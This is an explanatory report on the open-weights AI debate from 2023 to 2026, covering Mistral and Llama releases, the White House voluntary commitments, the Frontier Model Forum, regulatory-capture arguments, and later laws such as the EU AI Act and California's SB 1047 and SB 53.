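On September 27 the French startup Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a torrent link. The company reported that the model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark it tried, with about half as many parameters. Mistral used the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't limit the number of users or list forbidden purposes. This met the objections to Meta's licence terms, though Mistral did not publish its training data. The release also went further than Meta's in the direction that worried safety advocates, because Mistral said the chat version had no moderation mechanisms.

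Two days later, a small group led by the activist Holly Elmore protested outside Meta's office in San Francisco. They called the release of weights "irreversible proliferation", a term that recalls the spread of nuclear weapons. Meta had an office nearby, which made it an easier target than Mistral, and it had far more money to train larger models. But Mistral's release had just shown that persuading Meta to stop would not be enough, because a company a few months old could now produce a better small model and give it away with fewer conditions.

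The argument over the name also continued. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open source AI that requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a similar system. A model released under the Apache licence may not qualify under this definition, which makes "open weights" the more accurate term for most of the models people call open source.

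### How the thread's forecasts turned out

In the July thread, doctoboggan wondered whether GPT-4 had some secret ingredient or just a head start, in which case Llama would "be there soon". Famouswaffles thought the difference was scale and that GPT-4 had cost more than ten times as much to train, adding, "I don't see anyone training such a model and releasing it for free".

Meta did so a year later, in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and matched GPT-4 on many benchmarks. Famouswaffles was right about the expense but wrong to assume that no company would pay so much for a model it meant to give away. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Meta trained the new model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 43 times as much computing as the largest Llama 2.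 Doctoboggan's guess was more accurate, although OpenAI had improved its own models in the meantime, so Llama had only caught up with the GPT-4 of 2023.

Meta changed the license terms less than it changed the model. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* keeps the 700-million-user clause, counted from the new release date. Meta dropped the ban on using output to improve other models, but asked developers who released models improved this way to put "Llama" at the start of those models' names.

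Samwillis predicted in 2023 that free models would leave no business in selling exclusive ones, but the leading companies still sell access to closed models, and customers pay because those models are better. Several commenters also dismissed Google, whose unreleased models renewiltord called "vaporware". Meta's paper already showed Google's PaLM 2 ahead of Llama 2, and by 2026 Google's Gemini models were among the strongest.

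Few people in the thread foresaw that Chinese companies would take the lead in open-weight models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, under a licence with almost no restrictions. Alibaba and other Chinese developers also published strong models. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI had released open weights again in August 2025, though not for its most capable models.

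Meta had become more cautious by July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The people who had protested outside Meta's office could welcome that, but it fits the commercial explanations from the 2023 thread just as well, because Meta had less to gain from giving models away once Chinese companies were doing the same.

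## Voluntary commitments, the Frontier Model Forum and the fear of rules against open models

On July 21, three days after releasing Llama 2, Meta joined six other companies in making a set of safety promises to the White House. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a startup with its own chatbot. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight promises:

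1. Test new models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, partly with outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with governments and with each other.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Publish reports on what new models can and cannot do.
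7. Do research on social risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), lawyers at Allen & Overy, concluded in *Biden administration secures commitment* that probably nobody could enforce these promises directly. But the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step "must lead towards future binding regulations". People who feared such regulations therefore had reason to see the promises as a possible draft of them.

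No Hacker News thread on the promises has turned up, but programmers argued about them the same day on Slashdot, another discussion site. In Slashdot's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon Pledge To Watermark AI Content* (2023), Baron_Yam called a corporate pledge worthless without a law and serious penalties behind it. Luckyo asked how watermarks could matter when people were running image generators on their own computers. Narcc answered that a watermark would still help if it was on by default, because most people would never bother to remove it. Another commenter thought the big companies wanted small innovators they could crush or buy, not upstart rivals. Much of the thread was about watermarking text, though the detailed commitment covered only sound and images, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in a piece for the research organisation GovAI.

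### Whether the promises covered Llama 2

The White House limited the commitments about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as part of that frontier. Llama 2 did not qualify because it was well behind GPT-4 in Meta's own comparison. Meta had also already released it, and the testing and reporting commitments applied to new releases.

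If Meta had trained a model stronger than GPT-4, the commitments would have required it to test the model, publish a report, and guard the weights only until it chose to release them. The companies had promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights and to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", which means theft or a leak. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies had not said how they would decide whether to release weights on purpose, or what test results should stop them. Meta could therefore keep every promise and still release the weights of a model more powerful than any before it.

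The threshold fell in September, when eight more companies signed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered models more advanced than any the signing company had already produced, so a company far behind GPT-4 could come within their scope by improving on its own earlier work. If Meta had signed this version before July 18, the promises would have covered Llama 2, because it was stronger than the first LLaMA. Opponents of licensing feared that legal thresholds would fall in this way. This one fell within two months, though the document was voluntary and still allowed companies to release weights.

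### A forum without Meta

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum as a place to share safety information, as they had promised the White House. They planned to agree on best practices, build a public library of tests for advanced models, and set up secure ways to tell each other and governments about risks. They also promised an advisory board and a charter. They did not mention licensing or open weights in the announcement.

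Forum members had to develop and deploy frontier models, which the founders defined as models exceeding "the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes everyone, because a deployed model already exists. Even on a looser reading, Google and Anthropic might not have qualified, because GPT-4 was ahead of anything they had released. Members also had to show a strong commitment to safety, and the founders would judge who did. The founders could have used such a vague test to keep out a rival, but they invited other developers to join and gave no sign of having turned Meta away.

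On the EA Forum, one commenter thought much better of the Frontier Model Forum after noticing that Meta was not a member, because this suggested that members had to give up risky practices. Another replied that Meta did not seem to be "frozen out" and hoped it would improve its safety work and join. Meta and Amazon both joined in May 2024. Two months later Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, so members evidently did not have to keep their models closed.

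Some observers thought the Frontier Model Forum could become an industry lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, that companies would always know more about their models than regulators did. Lawmakers would have to rely on that knowledge, and Fagan thought it was their job, not the companies', to prevent undue influence. He worried about a form of regulatory capture in which the industry helped write lax rules, while many Hacker News users feared a form in which strict rules could be met only by large companies.

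### The regulatory capture argument

The version that worried supporters of open models has five steps, and the evidence for them in 2023 was uneven:

1. Leading companies warn of extreme danger. They had done so publicly, most clearly in the May statement on extinction.
2. They ask for licences or expensive tests. Some had. Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, and Microsoft published a similar plan in May. Google told US officials in June that it preferred to leave oversight mainly to existing agencies.
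3. Large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. This was plausible, but nobody had measured it for AI. As an illustration, a $2 million audit adds 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but costs ten times the whole budget of a $200,000 project.
4. The rules apply to small and open developers as well. This was conjecture, and OpenAI had proposed exempting them.
5. Those developers give up, and the leading companies keep the market. This was also conjecture, and it depended on the fourth step.

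A commenter on LessWrong applied the third step to each of the White House promises. The commenter argued that the promises would cost large companies little, because they already test their products to make them reliable and guard their weights as trade secrets. A startup would have to pay for testing and reports before it had earned any money. The commenter concluded that the promises would entrench the rich companies once they became legal requirements. The point about large companies is persuasive, since they did have commercial reasons to do much of what they promised. The conclusion holds only if lawmakers copy the promises and also apply them to models that aren't beyond the frontier.

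Other LessWrong users had nearly the opposite complaint. One disliked the promise to build frontier systems for society's benefit and wanted companies to commit to slowing down. Another saw the list as permission to "blast ahead" with more powerful models.

In *Llama 2 from Meta*, on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that regulatory capture was "at an all-time high in AI". But the United States had no AI licensing law to capture in July 2023, so Lambert and others were describing an attempt to influence future rules. It is easier to show that such an attempt was made than that it succeeded.

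A proposal may be right even if it would enrich its sponsor. Large drug companies benefit when the cost of clinical trials keeps small rivals out, and the trials still catch dangerous drugs. The people who complained of regulatory capture often had interests of their own. Meta and the investors in AI startups stood to gain if governments left open models alone. Knowing who profits is a reason to check a proposal carefully, but it doesn't tell us how dangerous the models are or whether a cheaper rule would work as well.

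### Licensing and Jeremy Howard's reply

The fullest case for licensing that summer was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors published in early July. They argued that ordinary product rules might fail because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent a deployed model from causing harm, and models can spread quickly once someone steals or publishes them. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report their most capable models, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release or even the training of such models. Developers would have to assess the risks before release, let outsiders check their work and keep watching for problems afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that such regulation could burden competition and be open to capture.

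Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches programmers machine learning, replied within days in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment". He noted that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, but his main argument does not depend on their motives. It starts by supposing that AI may become enormously powerful.

Howard argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. People inside a few companies would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones. Anyone who wanted power would then try to steal a full model, bribe someone for access to one, or spend around $100 million training one. Governments could not easily stop unlicensed training, because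 volunteers could pool the graphics cards in their gaming computers. Howard thought effective enforcement would require surveillance of everyone's computers.

Licensing could stop law-abiding volunteers but fail to stop thieves and rich organisations, so Howard can consistently argue that it would be both ineffective and dangerous. On this reading, his argument is about who ends up with the strongest models, and it would hold even if every regulator were honest.

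Howard wanted to regulate how people use AI instead. Someone who did harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass an audit first. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Anderljung and colleagues had already argued that regulators who wait for deployment may miss abilities that only intensive testing reveals. Their case is strongest for open weights, because nobody could withdraw the model and a penalty after a catastrophe would come too late. Howard's approach works better for everyday harms, where a court can identify the person responsible.

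A co-author later defended the paper on the EA Forum. He still saw a good case for some forms of licensing despite the concern about centralised power, and expected open-source supporters to be angry about it "no matter how nicely your white papers are written".

### The Senate framework and the European draft

Blumenthal and Hawley had already alarmed supporters of open models with their June letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak. In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a threat to open source. He thought officials had reason to "throw open source under the bus" because it is hard to control, and makers of proprietary software had reason to do so because it competes with them.

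In September, Blumenthal and Hawley went further. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* called for compulsory disclosure by developers and human review of important automated decisions. An independent body would issue licences, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that companies would need a licence to work on language models like GPT-4 and for high-risk uses such as face recognition. They would have to test for harm before release and disclose failures afterwards.

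Two senators were now proposing a compulsory permit, which was better evidence for the capture argument than anything in the White House promises. Their example was GPT-4, a level that Llama 3.1 reached a year later. A threshold fixed there would soon have caught open models as well, which was a weakness in the usual reassurance about thresholds. Congress did not enact the framework.

European lawmakers were much closer to passing a law. In June 2023 the European Parliament had approved a draft of the AI Act that would impose duties on developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt), including models released under open-source licences. On July 26 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other organisations published a paper asking lawmakers to make clear that sharing a component in a public repository would not by itself create legal duties, and to make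 the requirements for foundation models proportionate. They did not want a complete exemption.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in 2024. It divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and checked whether each company's public disclosures by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what each item described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

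The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, or about 8 out of a possible 48 (three items for each of 16 companies). Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero, which means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Some signatories hardly developed models at all. Outsiders had little chance of checking whether Meta protected its unreleased weights, but its score doesn't show that they were unprotected, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its security.

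The six highest scorers were the Frontier Model Forum's members at the time, including Meta. This is weak evidence that only rich companies can comply, because Apple, Nvidia and IBM were also rich and all scored lower. Companies that sold leading models probably had more to report and more reason to report it. The scores also can't show how much the promises changed what the companies did, since they might have done many of these things anyway. The White House had set up no system for monitoring compliance, which supports the Slashdot complaint about pledges without a law.

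### How later laws treated open models

The final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gave open developers part of what GitHub and Hugging Face had wanted. Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare some of the technical documents that others must. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 calculations in training. A common estimate of the calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

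Llama 2: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10^23

Llama 3.1: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

Llama 2 is at about a twelfth of the threshold, and the largest Llama 3.1 model is at more than three times it. A fixed threshold therefore caught a leading open model within a year, much as critics of licensing had expected. The consequences were milder than they had feared, because the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks but may still release the weights. The European Commission also decided that a licence that limits the number of users does not count as open source. Meta's 700-million-user clause disqualifies its models from the open-source exemption whatever their size, which gives legal weight to the objection on Hacker News to calling Llama 2 open source.

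President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and commissioned a study of open weights. NTIA, a government agency, asked for public comments in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* and mentioned dangers such as mass disinformation and fake intimate images. In July 2024 the agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

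California came closer to a rule that open developers disliked when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut them down. Critics had objected that nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded, and the bill's sponsor had limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

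OpenAI, Google, Meta and Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, opposed SB 1047. Anthropic thought the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. The opposition of OpenAI and Google is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading companies want expensive rules to shut out small competitors. It fits better with the suspicion that they support regulation in general but resist specific rules that would bind them.

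California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both put their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a licence to train a model or release its weights. The revenue threshold exempts volunteers and startups from most of these duties, so the fourth step of the capture argument has not held in either state so far. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and the threshold would also exempt a small company with an exceptionally capable model.

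Disputes about open source continued over narrower rules. In 2026 GitHub, Mozilla and other organisations told California legislators that part of SB 1000, an amendment to the state's AI transparency law, conflicted with open-source licences. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, published a template letter for people who disagreed. The letter accused the companies of "purposely misunderstanding" the licences to defeat a law they disliked.

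### The open letters of 2026

By the summer of 2026 several companies once accused of wanting to suppress open models were publicly defending them. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described a letter of July 24 that Microsoft had organised and 235 companies had signed, including Amazon, Nvidia and Y Combinator. OpenAI added its name later. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and fix the weaknesses of open ones. Howard had made much the same case in 2023. The signatories also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's output, which Meta had forbidden in the Llama 2 licence.

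Willison read the letter as an attempt to head off government limits on open weights, so the fear of such limits had clearly persisted. But Microsoft and OpenAI, which had helped found the Frontier Model Forum, signed the letter, so it is difficult to describe the Forum's members as united against open models.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, stating that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people might use AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The statement addresses the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban, but it doesn't fully address the older worry about cost, because a rule can make open release impractical without forbidding it. A crackdown on distillation would also protect the leading companies from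 rivals that use their models' output to catch up.

The suspicion persists on Hacker News. In a short, more recent thread about an OpenAI policy document, SilverElfin called the proposal for mandatory evaluations of frontier models "a blueprint for regulatory capture". SilverElfin believed OpenAI and Anthropic had no "moats", or lasting advantages over competitors, and needed fear and control to create them.

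On July 28, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Howard had already objected to leading companies calling for a slowdown. In a June thread that Willison quoted, Howard argued that a company that had the best model and wanted everyone to slow down should make sure its own staff could not use it. He still wanted to open up even self-improving AI and "democratize it as much as possible".
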